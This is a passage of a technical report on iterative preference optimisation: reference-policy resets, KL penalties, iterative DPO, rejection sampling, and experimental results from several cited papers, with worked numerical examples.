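of the maximum. To see why, compare π_t with a policy that samples from π_0 but keeps only the best responses. The KL divergence of that policy from π_0 is log(1/p(x)). Since π_t is optimal for KL weight β/t, its reward can fall short of the maximum by at most β/t times this divergence. Jensen's inequality then gives log C. Poor coverage therefore costs little: a best response that appears once in 10,000 answers gives log C = 9.2.

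### Updating without losing the target

Developers can update the reference and still aim for π*. If round s uses KL weight β_s, the final policy is

π_T(a|x) ∝ π_0(a|x) · exp(r(x,a) · (1/β_1 + … + 1/β_T)).

The final policy equals π* exactly when the inverse weights from all rounds add up to 1/β. For a target of β = 0.1, five equal rounds should each use a weight of 0.5, five times the target. The policies pass through the Gibbs policies for weights 0.5, 0.25, 0.167 and 0.125 before reaching the one for 0.1. Developers have to fix the number of rounds in advance or track how much of the 1/β total they have used.

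Another option is to penalise distance from both policies, with weight β on the divergence from π_0 and weight κ on the divergence from the latest policy. The solution of each round is

π_t ∝ π_0^(1−α) · π_(t−1)^α · exp(r/(β + κ)), with α = κ/(β + κ).

Repeating this update converges to π* for any κ, because the second penalty is zero at the limit. With β = κ = 1, the better response in the example has probability 0.622 after one round, 0.679 after two and 0.725 after five, approaching 0.731. INPO, a self-play method, uses the same mixture of references, but with preference probabilities in place of rewards. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reproduce its update in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator*.

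### Mirror descent and the natural policy gradient

Using the latest policy as the reference makes the update a form of mirror descent, which improves a linear approximation of the objective while penalising distance from the current point. Expected reward is already linear in the response probabilities, so no approximation is needed. With KL divergence as the distance, the update is exactly π_t ∝ π_(t−1) · exp(r/β), where β is the KL weight and 1/β is the step size. With a fixed reference and an exact oracle, each round instead solves the same problem again with a better reward estimate.

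With linear rewards, each reference update is also a natural policy gradient step. If the policy is proportional to π_0(a|x) · exp(⟨w, φ(x,a)⟩), the ordinary gradient of expected reward with respect to w is Fθ, where F is the covariance matrix of the features under the current policy, computed for each prompt and then averaged over prompts. The natural gradient multiplies this by F⁻¹, which leaves θ. A step of size 1/β therefore changes w to w + θ/β, just as one reference update does.

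Ordinary gradient training can be slow because of the factor F. If the policy rarely varies a feature, F is close to zero in that direction, and so is the gradient, even if the feature adds a lot of reward.

### Errors in the estimated reward

When the reference is updated each round, the exponent of the final policy contains the sum of r̂_s/β_s, where r̂_s is the reward estimate from round s. Under the round-weight rule, the final policy is therefore the Gibbs policy of a weighted average of all the estimates, including early ones based on little data. With a fixed reference, the final policy is computed from the latest estimate alone.

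The difference is modest if the errors are random. Suppose all batches are equally informative, each refit pools the data so far, and the rounds have equal weights. The average of the T estimates then has an error variance 2 − H_T/T times that of the last estimate, where H_T = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/T. Because of the quadratic relation between reward error and policy loss, the expected loss grows by the same factor, which is 1.54 for five batches and never exceeds 2. If each refit uses only the newest batch, the errors are independent, and their average is about as precise as one pooled fit. The reference then retains the information from earlier batches, but this works only if every batch measures every direction that matters.

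Persistent errors do more harm when the reference is updated, especially if β stays constant. Suppose β = 0.1 and the learner overrates one of two equally good responses by 0.1 for five rounds. With a fixed reference, the policy gives that response 73.1% of the time in each round. With an updated reference, the share rises to 99.3% by the fifth round. If a new batch then corrects the error, the fixed-reference policy returns to 50% in the next round, but the updated one stays at 99.3% because a reward difference of zero leaves the policy equal to its reference. If both responses in each pair come from this policy, only 1.3% of the pairs contain both alternatives, so further evidence also arrives slowly.

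Keeping both penalties avoids this problem. Each round multiplies the influence of an old estimate by α, so with κ = β only 1/32 of it remains after five more rounds.

### Which guarantees survive an update

Updating the reference policy does not affect the error bound for θ̂, because the reference appears in neither the likelihood nor Σ. For the same reason, the potential lemma still limits how often the learner can compare an uncertain pair.

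The conversions from reward error to policy loss also hold within each round, but for that round's objective. They compare the new policy with the normalised π_(t−1) · exp(r*/β), a target that changes each round. The enhancer theorem of Xiong and colleagues changes in the same way. If the candidates include the changing target, the proof still shows that a good round exists, but the policy in that round is only close to the best update of the previous policy and may be far from π*.

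Greedy sampling loses more from updating the reference policy. For rewards between 0 and 1, its guarantees rely on each response's probability staying within a factor of e^(1/β) of its probability under π_0. After t updates at constant β, this factor becomes e^(t/β). At β = 1, it grows from 2.7 after one update to 148 after five. The round-weight rule keeps the factor at e^(1/β).

Huang and colleagues prove a guarantee made for updated references, and it allows approximate steps. Suppose the KL divergence of each new policy from that round's exact target is at most

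1/(64 · C · T² · log(eT)).

The final policy's expected reward is then within β · log(2C)/T of the maximum, and for most prompts every policy during training gives a best response at least half as often as π_0 does.

The formula sets a strict tolerance. In the two-response example with β = 1, it requires 14 rounds to reach a reward gap of 0.1, each with a divergence of at most about 0.00001, whereas exact updates would need only three rounds. If reward estimation is the only source of error, the estimated reward difference must be accurate to within about 0.01 in the first round. The allowed error grows to about 0.06 by the fifth round, because the same error shifts less probability once the policy is nearly deterministic. The theory assumes that the learner observes numerical rewards, so its sample counts do not carry over to human comparisons.

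### The case for updating: easier training

An exact oracle would leave little reason to reset the reference policy, because a fixed reference with a smaller β reaches the same policies in one step. The argument for resets applies to training by gradient steps.

A policy trained this way can lose its best responses while its average reward improves. Suppose π_0 gives three responses with probabilities 20%, 70% and 10%, and their rewards are 1, 0.95 and 0. Ordinary gradient ascent changes each response's logit at a rate equal to its probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. The logit of the response with reward 0.95 rises more than twice as fast as that of the best response, so the best response's probability starts to fall. A KL penalty towards π_0 does not prevent this initial fall, because its gradient is zero at π_0. An exact Gibbs step at β = 1 would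 raise the best response's probability from 20% to 22%.

Huang and colleagues call the severe form of this effect coverage collapse. In their one-prompt example, π_0 gives the best response with probability at least 1/6. REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, still drives that probability down to about e^(−c/√ε), where c is a constant, before the policy gets within ε of the maximum reward. Getting that close takes a number of gradient steps exponential in 1/√ε, even with exact gradients. Adding a KL penalty towards π_0 does not change this, because β must be of order ε to allow a policy that good, and a penalty that weak counteracts the loss only after most of the coverage is gone.

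Resets allow a much stronger penalty. Huang and colleagues set β to about the size of the rewards, which keeps every policy in a round within a constant factor of the previous one. With this penalty and linear features, a simplified version of PPO with resets needs on the order of C · B³/ε³ gradient steps, up to logarithmic factors.

They suggest that online DPO with a fixed reference is prone to the same collapse, because it has the same optimum as the KL-regularised objective. This does not follow from their theorem, which covers only REINFORCE, and two losses with the same optimum can lead training along different paths. The lower bound of Xie and colleagues, from the section on exploration bonuses, is more direct evidence that online DPO can stall at small β.

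### Experiments with reference resets

*Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov et al., 2024) introduced TR-DPO, which updates the reference policy during DPO on a fixed dataset. A hard update copies the current policy into the reference every τ training steps. A soft update runs after every step and moves the reference's parameters a fraction α of the way towards the current policy's.

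Gorbatovski and colleagues motivate the updates by the curvature of the DPO loss, which contains the slope of the sigmoid at the implied reward difference. This slope falls from 0.25 towards zero as training separates the two responses. They suspect that this makes it hard to reverse a common fault of DPO, in which the probabilities of both responses fall and those of sequences outside the data rise. Resetting the reference policy to the current policy returns the implied difference to zero and restores the curvature. In a small artificial problem, ordinary DPO moved probability to sequences outside the data, and TR-DPO moved less.

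Updating the reference policy raised DPO's win rate by 8.4 percentage points on a summarisation task with a 6.9-billion-parameter model, and by 9.5 points on general benchmarks with Llama 3.

The closed form would give an effective KL weight of β/(k + 1) if DPO converged after each of k hard updates. TR-DPO therefore also weakens the penalty, which may explain part of its gains, since lowering β alone can help. Liu and colleagues varied β with a fixed reference and measured scores on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark. One model's score rose from 14.0 at β = 0.1 to 16.3 at 0.01, then fell to 12.4 at 0.005. Another model scored highest at 0.02 and produced degenerate output at 0.005. However, Gorbatovski and colleagues report that TR methods gave better responses than the ordinary methods at the same KL divergence from the starting model, which counts against this explanation.

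*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) includes a cleaner comparison. One run reset the reference after each iteration and held β constant, while another kept the original reference and used β/i in iteration i. By the closed form, both runs have the same optimal policy in every iteration. With the reference fixed, lowering β in this way clearly improved on keeping it constant, but resetting the reference did better still. The paper attributes this to the penalty after a reset keeping the policy near responses on which the reward model has proved reliable. Whether or not this explanation is right, the gap between the two runs must come from imperfect training, since exact training would produce identical policies.

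Developers also reset the reference when training reasoning models. In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), the KL term came to dominate the loss as training went on, and updates shrank. *Scaling Up RL* therefore periodically replaced the reference with a recent snapshot of the policy and reset the optimiser's state. With a fixed reference, updates should shrink near π*, where the gradients of the reward and the penalty cancel. Resetting the reference at that point changes the objective, which makes sense if the developers trust the reward and want more of it. Part of the benefit may come from resetting the optimiser at the same time.

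### Errors carried over between rounds

In *TPMM-DPO*, Fu and Xue (2026) tested the opposite worry, that each new reference carries over the mistakes of the previous one. They ran three rounds of iterative DPO on a model with 3 billion parameters, using a reward model to label the pairs and then reversing a random share of the labels. The table gives win rates against the model before DPO when the reference is either the latest policy or a merged model whose parameters are a learned weighted average of all policies so far.

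| Labels reversed | Latest policy, rounds 1–3 | Merged model, rounds 1–3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.2, 62.0, 63.9 | 58.2, 66.1, 70.8 |
| 10% | 56.8, 61.5, 59.7 | 56.8, 62.9, 68.4 |
| 30% | 53.0, 55.4, 53.2 | 53.0, 57.4, 58.9 |
| 70% | 49.2, 46.7, 42.8 | 49.2, 48.5, 46.4 |

The bottom row fits the closed form. When most labels are wrong, the data favour the worse response, and each update adds more of the reversed reward. The declines at 10% and 30% need another explanation, because those labels still favour the better response on average.

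Merging past policies into the reference slows the drift. In the linear model, averaging parameters averages the vectors w. If the reference is the plain average of all policies so far, including π_0, the exponent after t rounds is H_t · r/β instead of t · r/β. The coefficient of r/β is then 1.83 instead of 3 after three rounds, and 5.2 instead of 100 after a hundred. In the experiment at 10% noise, a plain average avoided the late decline, with win rates of 62.4% and 63.7% in rounds two and three, but the learned weights did better. Fu and Xue reported no run with the initial model kept as the reference, so their results do not show whether a fixed reference would have avoided the decline.

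### Cycles and concentration

*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He et al., 2026) studies what happens over many rounds when the current policy π_t influences both sampling and the reference. The reference in each round is proportional to π_t^α · π_0^(1−α), so α = 0 keeps it fixed at π_0 and α = 1 replaces it with π_t. A share λ of the sampled responses comes from the current policy and the rest from a fixed distribution.

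Their main analysis uses Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), which maximises the probability of beating a sampled response, minus a KL penalty. Under IPO, the sampling policy also affects the objective, because it determines which responses the trained policy has to beat.

Some preferences have no consistent ranking. Suppose people prefer response 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1, each with probability 1/2 + a. By symmetry, giving all three equally often is a fixed point of the dynamics. With β in this report's sense (the paper uses its inverse), Chen and colleagues prove that the policy circles around this point without settling when

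α² + a²λ²/(3β²) > 1.

A policy that favours response 1 makes response 3 the best reply, favouring 3 makes 2 the best reply, and favouring 2 makes 1 the best reply again. With α = 1, the policy cycles for every β as long as some responses come from the current policy. A fixed reference (α = 0) does not always prevent cycling. If each response beats the next 80% of the time and all samples come from the current policy, the policy still cycles whenever β is below 0.17.

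The Bradley–Terry model excludes such cycles, because the three preferences would require r_1 > r_2 > r_3 > r_1. Under this model, the policy can instead fail by becoming too concentrated. Chen and colleagues prove that, for a class of rankings that includes Bradley–Terry, the policy converges to the single best response when α = 1. When α is below 1, some randomness remains, but less of it as α approaches 1.

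For a known reward, the closed form gives the policies' exact limit as π_0 · exp(r/(β(1 − α))), normalised. Mixing the references therefore multiplies the effective KL weight by 1 − α. At β = 1 and α = 0.9, the better response in the two-response example ends up with probability above 0.9999. In this formula, π_0 keeps its full weight and the reward term grows, although Chen and colleagues attribute the concentration to a gradual dilution of the fixed reference. They also present the mixture as a model of TR-DPO, but TR-DPO's soft update averages the current policy with the previous reference. Nothing keeps that reference close to π_0, so with exact refits it drifts without limit for any α above zero.

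Their simulations used preference matrices for four responses, built from human ratings in the HelpSteer dataset. A larger α or a smaller β increased oscillation for the 118 matrices with cyclic preferences and concentration for the 4,924 with consistent rankings. The cycles arose because each pair of responses was compared on a randomly chosen quality, such as helpfulness or correctness, so the number of cyclic matrices does not measure how often people's overall preferences are cyclic. The simulations updated probabilities directly and did not train a language model.

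### A claim that iterative DPO converges to a fixed optimum

Li and colleagues claim that iterative DPO with the latest policy as reference moves closer to a fixed optimal policy in every round. They define this optimum, here called π°, as proportional to exp(r*(x,a)), and state that

KL(π°‖π_(t+1)) ≤ KL(π°‖π_t) − KL(π_(t+1)‖π_t).

The two-response example contradicts this. With β = 1 and an even π_0, π° gives the better response with probability 0.731, and the first round reaches it exactly. Later updates move the policy away from π°, and the divergence KL(π°‖π_t) rises from 0 after one round to 0.083 after two, 0.27 after three and 0.77 after five.

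The last step of the proof wrongly assumes that π° has the highest possible expected reward. A policy proportional to exp(r*) does not, because it sometimes gives worse responses. The inequality holds if the comparison policy gives only the best responses, and it then shows the same drift towards reward maximisation as the closed form. A policy that mixes responses of unequal reward is never a fixed point of this update.

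The same paper's result for SPIN, a method that imitates example answers, is sound for β ≥ 1. In that range, the updated policy is proportional to π_t^(1−1/β) · π_data^(1/β), where π_data is the distribution of the examples. The push towards the examples weakens as the policy approaches them, while the push from a fixed reward is equally strong in every round.

### Traits that grow from round to round

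Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, tested whether repeated training strengthens a model's traits. They gave a small language model a trait, such as superstitious optimism or a mystical tone, then ran several cycles of DPO. The preferred responses came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the initial model, to imitate users who always prefer the newest version. Another language model scored how strongly the trait appeared.

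The optimistic and mystical traits grew reliably, in some runs to an extreme, when each cycle continued from the previous model. They mostly did not grow when each cycle restarted from the initial model. The exception was a setup with a constant learning rate and a large dataset, where growth stopped after the second cycle.

Roe and colleagues always used the checkpoint that started a cycle as that cycle's reference. The starting policy and the reference therefore changed together, so this result is not clear evidence against updating the reference.

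Theory can separate the two. Let u_t be the log-ratio log(π_t/π_0), which measures how far the model has moved. With unlimited data, the reward that best distinguishes the latest model's responses from the initial model's is u_(t−1) itself. Exact DPO would then give, up to a constant for each prompt,

u_t = (1 + 1/β) · u_(t−1) with the latest model as reference,

u_t = (1/β) · u_(t−1) with the initial model as reference.

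With exact training at β = 0.1, one of the values in the experiment, the log-ratio would grow elevenfold per cycle in the first case and tenfold in the second. In the experiment, however, rapid growth occurred mostly in one of the two arms, probably because each cycle was short and moved the model only slightly from its starting weights. These small moves add up when the next cycle continues from the latest model, but a restart discards them. If so, the starting policy accounts for much of the difference between the arms. A run that continued from the latest model but kept the initial one as the reference would test this directly.

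## Iterative DPO and rejection sampling as implementations

The theorems assume an exact policy-improvement oracle, which developers have to replace with training and sampling. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) can fit the reward and produce its Gibbs policy in one step if π_0 stays the reference policy and several other conditions hold. Rejection sampling is designed to produce the same policy by filtering the model's responses. Both methods still require finding good responses that π_0 rarely gives, and for small β this can take far more samples than there are human labels.

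### One loss for the reward and the policy

DPO minimises the sum of −log σ(r_π(x,a⁺) − r_π(x,a⁻)) over all comparisons, where a⁺ is the preferred response and a⁻ is the rejected one. The reward implied by the policy is r_π(x,a) = β log(π(a|x)/π_0(a|x)).

With linear rewards, each candidate policy is the Gibbs policy π_θ of a reward ⟨θ, φ⟩, and its implied reward is ⟨θ, φ(x,a)⟩ − β log Z_θ(x). The last term is the same for both responses, so it cancels in the difference between their implied rewards. The DPO loss is then the negative log-likelihood of θ, which a learner also minimises when it fits a separate reward model. Minimising it therefore gives the Gibbs policy of the maximum-likelihood estimate θ̂ directly, without computing Z_θ(x).

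The equivalence requires that both methods use the same comparisons, that DPO keep π_0 as its reference, that the policies available to DPO be exactly the Gibbs policies of the candidate rewards, and that both methods find the global optimum. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proved this for general reward classes with β = 1. Kang extends it to the whole loop by showing that exact online DPO produces the same sequence of policies as refitting the reward to all the data in every round and computing its Gibbs policy from π_0. Under these conditions, the guarantees for the main policy also cover iterative DPO.

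The same substitution works for a modified reward. Xiong and colleagues use it to make DPO pessimistic by subtracting an uncertainty Γ(x,a) from each estimated reward. The term inside the sigmoid then becomes

r_π(x,a⁺) − r_π(x,a⁻) + Γ(x,a⁺) − Γ(x,a⁻).

If the data call for a reward difference of 1 and the preferred response is more uncertain by 0.4, the policy only has to imply a difference of 0.6. (The published loss lacks a minus sign, so minimising it as printed would reverse the preferences.)

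### Why a language model may not match the formula

A language model writes one token at a time, and the next-token probabilities of a Gibbs policy depend on everything that could follow. Suppose a response has two tokens, and π_0 starts with A or B equally often. After A it writes a good ending half the time, and after B only 5% of the time. A good ending has reward 1 and any other has reward 0. At β = 0.1, the Gibbs policy starts with A 91% of the time because good endings are more likely after A. A model in which only the last layer can change can make this shift only if its features at the first token already encode how likely each choice is to lead to a good ending. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, prove that models of this kind cannot always represent the Gibbs policy of a linear reward.

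Even with the rest of the network frozen, a policy trained with DPO has far more free parameters than a reward model. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, Zhou and Cai, 2026) points out that a reward model's last layer has one weight per feature, while a language model's output layer has one per feature for every token in the vocabulary. With 4,096 features and 50,000 tokens, that is 4,096 weights against 205 million. In a test with randomly reversed preference labels, a DPO policy memorised the labels, but a reward model with the same backbone stayed at chance. A bound that depends on the number of features d therefore describes the reward model much better than it describes the policy.

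### A round of iterative DPO

The version closest to the theory has four steps in each round:

1. Draw m new prompts. For each one, sample one response from the latest policy and one from a second policy, such as π_0.
2. Ask a person which response is better, and add the comparison to the earlier ones.
3. Starting from the weights of π_0, minimise the DPO loss on all comparisons so far, with π_0 as the reference.
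4. Use the resulting model to generate responses in the next round.

After the last round, the developers pick the trained model that performs best on a validation set. In practice, each part of the round departs from the theorems.

| Part of the round | In the theorems | In practice |
|---|---|---|
| Features | Known and fixed | Change as training adjusts every layer |
| Optimisation | Finds the exact maximum of the likelihood | Stops after a few passes through the data |
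| Second response | Comes from π_0 or from the most uncertain policy within a limit | Comes from π_0, another checkpoint, a different temperature or best-of-n |
| Labels | People choose with Bradley–Terry probabilities | A reward model often supplies the labels |

Approximate optimisation affects which checkpoint is best. Xiong and colleagues found that the DPO checkpoint with the lowest validation loss usually did not have the highest reward, and that the best model could appear after two or three passes through the data. In the exact theory, a lower validation loss means a more accurate estimate of people's choice probabilities, but a trained network's responses can improve while this estimate gets worse.

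Replacing people with a reward model can remove the randomness from the labels. If the true reward difference is 1, people choose the worse response in about 269 of 1,000 comparisons, and DPO estimates the size of the difference from how often they do so. If the response with the higher reward model score is always labeled the better one, all 1,000 labels are identical. The likelihood then keeps rising as the implied difference grows, and only a limit on θ or the end of training stops it. The distance from π_0 then depends on the learning rate and the number of training steps as well as on β.

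In the iterative DPO that Zhang and colleagues tested, the current policy generates several responses to each prompt, and a fixed preference model selects the pair it can rank with the most confidence. DPO then trains on that pair as if the ranking were certain. Each round uses a different part of the prompt set.

### Three methods with similar names

Many papers call best-of-n selection "rejection sampling", but statistical rejection sampling is a different method, which John von Neumann described in 1951. To sample from the Gibbs policy of a reward r, the learner draws a response from π_0 and accepts it with probability

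exp((r(x,a) − R(x))/β),

where R(x) is the highest reward any response to the prompt can have. At β = 0.1, the learner always accepts a response with the highest reward and accepts one that falls short by 0.1 about 37% of the time. The accepted responses follow exactly the Gibbs policy.

Rejection Sampling Optimization (RSO) combines this procedure with DPO. It fits a reward to the offline comparisons, draws approximate samples from that reward's Gibbs policy, labels pairs of them with the fitted reward, and trains on these pairs with DPO. The sampling makes the training responses more like the target policy's. According to Xiong and colleagues, RSO's developers found that offline data hurt DPO most when the responses in the data differed strongly from those of the target policy.

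Best-of-n, a rough substitute for the enhancer, keeps the highest-scoring of n responses. Only the order of the rewards matters, so neither β nor the size of a reward difference affects which response it keeps.

Reward-ranked fine-tuning (RAFT) trains the model to imitate its own best-of-n responses, then repeats this with the new model. It needs no comparisons during training and no DPO loss. If the imitation were perfect, t rounds would give the best of n^t responses from π_0, because each response sampled after the first round would already be the best of n from the previous model. For example, three rounds with n = 8 would give the best of 512. *RLHF Workflow* notes that Llama 2's developers combined this kind of fine-tuning with PPO.

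The table compares the ideal form of each method on a prompt with two possible responses, at β = 0.1. The last three columns show how often the resulting policy gives the better response.

| Better response under π_0 | Reward difference | Gibbs policy | Best-of-8 | RAFT, three rounds of best-of-8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.05 | 62% | 99.6% | nearly 100% |
| 50% | 1 | nearly 100% | 99.6% | nearly 100% |
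| 1% | 0.2 | 6.9% | 7.7% | 99.4% |
| 1% | 1 | 99.6% | 7.7% | 99.4% |

Best-of-8 almost eliminates a response that is only slightly worse, yet it rarely finds a much better response that π_0 produces 1% of the time. RAFT eventually finds it, but further rounds push the policy towards the top-ranked response, however small its advantage. A similar drift occurs when developers update the reference policy without changing β.

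### Reaching the Gibbs policy in stages

Statistical rejection sampling targets the right policy but can waste nearly all its samples. The average acceptance rate for a prompt is

E_(π_0)[exp((r(x,a) − R(x))/β)].

Xiong and colleagues consider a reward gap of 1 between an average response and the best one. At β = 0.1, the acceptance rate is e^(−10), or about 0.000045, so the learner draws about 22,000 samples for each one it accepts. The rate is this low only if almost every response has a reward well below the best. If π_0 produces a best response 5% of the time, the learner accepts at least 5% of its samples.

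The original implementation of RSO draws a fixed number of candidate responses and accepts a fixed number of them. When the true acceptance rate is too low to yield that many, the selected responses no longer follow the Gibbs policy, and Xiong and colleagues warn that training on them can give worse results than ordinary DPO.

Their solution, multi-step RSO, passes through a series of easier targets. With 11 steps, step i aims for

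π_i(a|x) ∝ π_0(a|x) · exp((i/11) · r(x,a)/β).

These are the Gibbs policies for KL weights of 1.1, 0.55, 0.37 and so on down to 0.1. Each step makes an eleventh of the total change, so the geometric mean of the 11 acceptance rates is e^(−10/11), or about 0.40. The rates start lower and rise as the policies improve.

The steps save samples only if the learner trains a model at each one. The acceptance rate in step i is (Z_i/Z_(i−1)) · exp(−R(x)/(11β)), where Z_i is the normalising constant of π_i. The intermediate constants cancel in the product of the 11 rates, which equals the original e^(−10). Passing responses from π_0 through 11 filters in a row would therefore reject as many as a single filter.

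Training a model on the accepted responses reduces the number of samples needed, because the model can generate as many new responses from the intermediate policy as the next step uses. Each accepted response then takes about 2.5 samples per step, or 27 over all 11 steps, instead of 22,000. This requires 11 training runs, and each run has to reproduce its target well enough for the next step to start from the right distribution.

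A high acceptance rate also does not mean that the learner finds better responses. Suppose one response has reward 1, all others have reward 0, and π_0 produces the good one once in 22,000 samples. The first step accepts about 40% of its samples, but a batch of 1,000 samples misses the good response 96% of the time, in which case a model trained on the accepted samples learns nothing about it.

The method works much better if the reward is the sum of many small improvements. Suppose there are ten qualities, each worth 0.1 and each present independently in 10% of responses. A response with all ten appears once in ten billion, and one-step rejection sampling accepts about one response in 4,500. But in every batch of 1,000, about 100 responses have each quality, so the model can learn to produce all ten more often at every step.

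Xiong and colleagues ran three steps of 25,000 prompts each, with DPO weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. For a reward gap of 1, exact rejection sampling through these weights would accept about 14%, 26% and 0.13% of samples, so the last step is by far the hardest. Weights of 0.3, 0.15 and 0.1 would make the steps equally hard, with about 3.6% of samples accepted at each. In practice, they chose the rejection-sampling weight separately, from values between 0.5 and 3, because larger values worked better. With these larger weights, more responses are accepted, but they come from a flatter distribution than the Gibbs policy at β = 0.1.

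### The computing cost of an exact oracle

Foster and colleagues study how many samples a learner needs from the language model in addition to its labels. Their cost measure is

M = the largest value of π*(a|x)/π_0(a|x) over all prompts and responses.

This is the inverse of the lowest acceptance rate that rejection sampling would have with the true reward. For rewards between 0 and 1, M is at most e^(1/β), which is about 22,000 at β = 0.1.

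In their framework, the learner knows the features of a response only after sampling it. Their lower bound holds even if the learner can sample from the Gibbs policy of any θ it chooses. On some problems, the learner either needs labels for at least an eighth as many responses as exist, or needs a number of samples of at least order

min(M, e^(1/(2β)), e^(β²d/2)).

Each of these problems has one good response, and only Gibbs policies with θ close to the true parameter give it often. The learner can either search through exponentially many directions for θ or sample from π_0 until the response appears. Both methods take many attempts when d is large and β is small. With β = 0.1 and at least 1,000 features, the bound's last two terms are 148 or more. With β = 0.04 and at least 15,625 features, they exceed 260,000. The bound is trivial for ten features at β = 0.1.

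Even with an exact oracle that turns any θ into a policy, learning can still be computationally hard, because the learner has to find a useful θ. Xiong and colleagues' comparison count does not include the computation needed for this search.

Exploration bonuses in the training loss do not solve the problem either. Foster and colleagues prove that an algorithm that collects all its data from Gibbs policies, as XPO does, cannot always be efficient in both labels and computing time. This holds even if the permitted time grows polynomially in e^(1/β), assuming a standard conjecture that certain logic problems take exponential time to solve. The enhancer is also a Gibbs policy, so the same obstacle very probably applies to it, although the theorem is about numerical rewards and not comparisons.

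Their own algorithm, SpannerSampling, draws more samples so that it needs fewer labels. It first draws many pairs of responses from π_0 and requests labels only for pairs whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold. The potential lemma bounds the number of such pairs, however many the learner draws. The algorithm then repeatedly refits the reward and samples from a modified Gibbs policy, which ignores estimated reward differences that are still too uncertain. Rejection sampling from π_0 produces each of these responses with about M draws.

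For rewards between 0 and 1, SpannerSampling needs about d²/(β · min(ε, β)) labels, ignoring constants and logarithms. The number of labels does not depend on M, but the number of samples is about M/β² times the square of the number of labels. With d = 10, β = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, it needs 100,000 labels and M trillion samples. No developer could generate that many samples even if M were 20, so the result separates what is possible in polynomial time from what is not, but does not provide a practical method. The final policy also needs about M draws from π_0 for every response.

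Working token by token can make M much smaller. If the optimal policy makes each of 100 tokens twice as likely as π_0 does, the ratio is 2^100 for the whole response but only 2 for each token. A second algorithm by Foster and colleagues takes advantage of this, but it also assumes that the optimal policy has a restricted token-by-token form, which the Gibbs policy of a linear reward may lack.

### The first experiments with iterative DPO

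Xiong and colleagues tested their methods on a language model with 3 billion parameters, trained on prompts from a public dataset of helpful dialogues. A reward model with 13 billion parameters, called the gold reward, replaced human judges for both labelling and evaluation. Offline DPO used 77,000 labelled comparisons. Iterative DPO used 25,000 of these and then collected 52,000 new ones, for the same total. It ran for three iterations, and the later iterations paired responses from the current model with responses from the initial model.

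| Method | Gold reward | Gold reward on unfamiliar prompts | Win rate against offline DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training | 0.27 | −0.21 | – |
| Offline DPO | 2.15 | 1.71 | 50% |
| RSO | 2.25 | 1.89 | 54% |
| Multi-step RSO | 2.59 | 2.41 | 63% |
| Iterative DPO | 2.67 | 2.46 | 67% |

The win rates also come from the gold reward model. When GPT-4 compared responses to 100 of the familiar prompts, iterative DPO beat offline DPO 42 times, lost 13 times and tied 45 times, which is unlikely to be chance. Multi-step RSO had 37 wins and 24 losses, which could be chance. On unfamiliar prompts, the published counts for iterative DPO are identical to those for RSO and do not match iterative DPO's reported score, so either the counts or the score must be wrong.

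Since each method used the same number of gold labels, the results suggest that comparisons on newer responses help more than additional offline ones. But multi-step RSO achieved 85% of the improvement over offline DPO without any new gold labels. Most of the gain may therefore come from training on better-matched responses, and a smaller part from new feedback.

Average response length also grew with each iteration, from 161 to 243 to 263. This may explain some of the increase in reward, because many reward models give higher scores to longer responses. Length does not explain all the differences between methods, since multi-step RSO had a much higher reward than offline DPO at nearly the same average length (240 versus 241).

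A larger test used a model with 7 billion parameters and explored by selecting the best of eight responses. After three iterations, the model won 30.49% of comparisons with a GPT-4 model on AlpacaEval 2, or 24.17% after a correction for length. A stronger reward model, more carefully filtered prompts and additional prompts written by ChatGPT raised the length-corrected win rate to 34.79%.

The experiments cannot test the rates in the theorem. Measuring a suboptimality gap requires the value of π*, which nobody knows for these models, and distinguishing a gap of order 1/√n from one of order 1/n requires runs with several dataset sizes. The experiments also did not vary the number of features or compare many small batches with a few large ones. They used three iterations, while the theorem requires more than 10,000 for 4,096 features. Training changed the networks' features, and no run used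 the enhancer that maximises uncertainty.

### Gains from repeated training without new labels

*RLHF Workflow* likewise replaced human judges during training, using a preference model fitted to a mixture of public datasets to label responses in each round. It also compared two preference model designs. A model that scored each response separately, as the Bradley–Terry assumption requires, reached 86.4% accuracy on reasoning comparisons, while one that read both responses together reached 94.7%. On ordinary chat, scoring separately was slightly more accurate, at 99.4% against 98.3%.

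When the reward model stays fixed, further rounds collect no new information about people's preferences. Suppose we label new pairs with Bradley–Terry probabilities under a fixed reward r̂. With unlimited pairs that cover all responses, exact DPO returns the Gibbs policy of r̂, which a single exact policy update would also produce. This policy's suboptimality gap depends on the errors in r̂, which more rounds cannot reduce. Swamy and colleagues make the same argument with the data processing inequality, the theorem that processing data cannot add information.

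Repeated training with a fixed reward model still often beats offline DPO. *RLHF Workflow* conjectures that reward models generalise better than policies. Swamy and colleagues examined several explanations and found most support for a similar one, which applies when judging an answer is simpler than writing one. In that case, a simple reward function is easier to learn from the data than a complicated policy, and later training only has to search among policies that are optimal for simple rewards. This advantage disappears under the conditions that make DPO and reward fitting equivalent, because the reward and policy classes then match.

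Zhang and colleagues tested this explanation with a model of 2.8 billion parameters. They fitted the reward model to the same comparisons as offline DPO and started it from the same weights, so iterative DPO had no extra preference data. They also introduced DP3O, which generates no new responses. It trains on the original pairs but replaces each label with the reward model's estimated probability, or with a mixture of that probability and the label. The table gives the average of two win rates, one against the starting model and one against the preferred responses in the dataset. A larger model supplied the true rewards. In two of the settings, they reversed a random share of the original labels.

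| Method | Original labels | 30% reversed | 45% reversed | Training time, original labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 63.3% | 49.1% | 37.6% | 0.92 hours |
| DP3O | 68.0% | 59.6% | 39.9% | 1.55 hours |
| Iterative DPO, three rounds | 72.7% | 54.4% | 11.3% | 2.67 hours |

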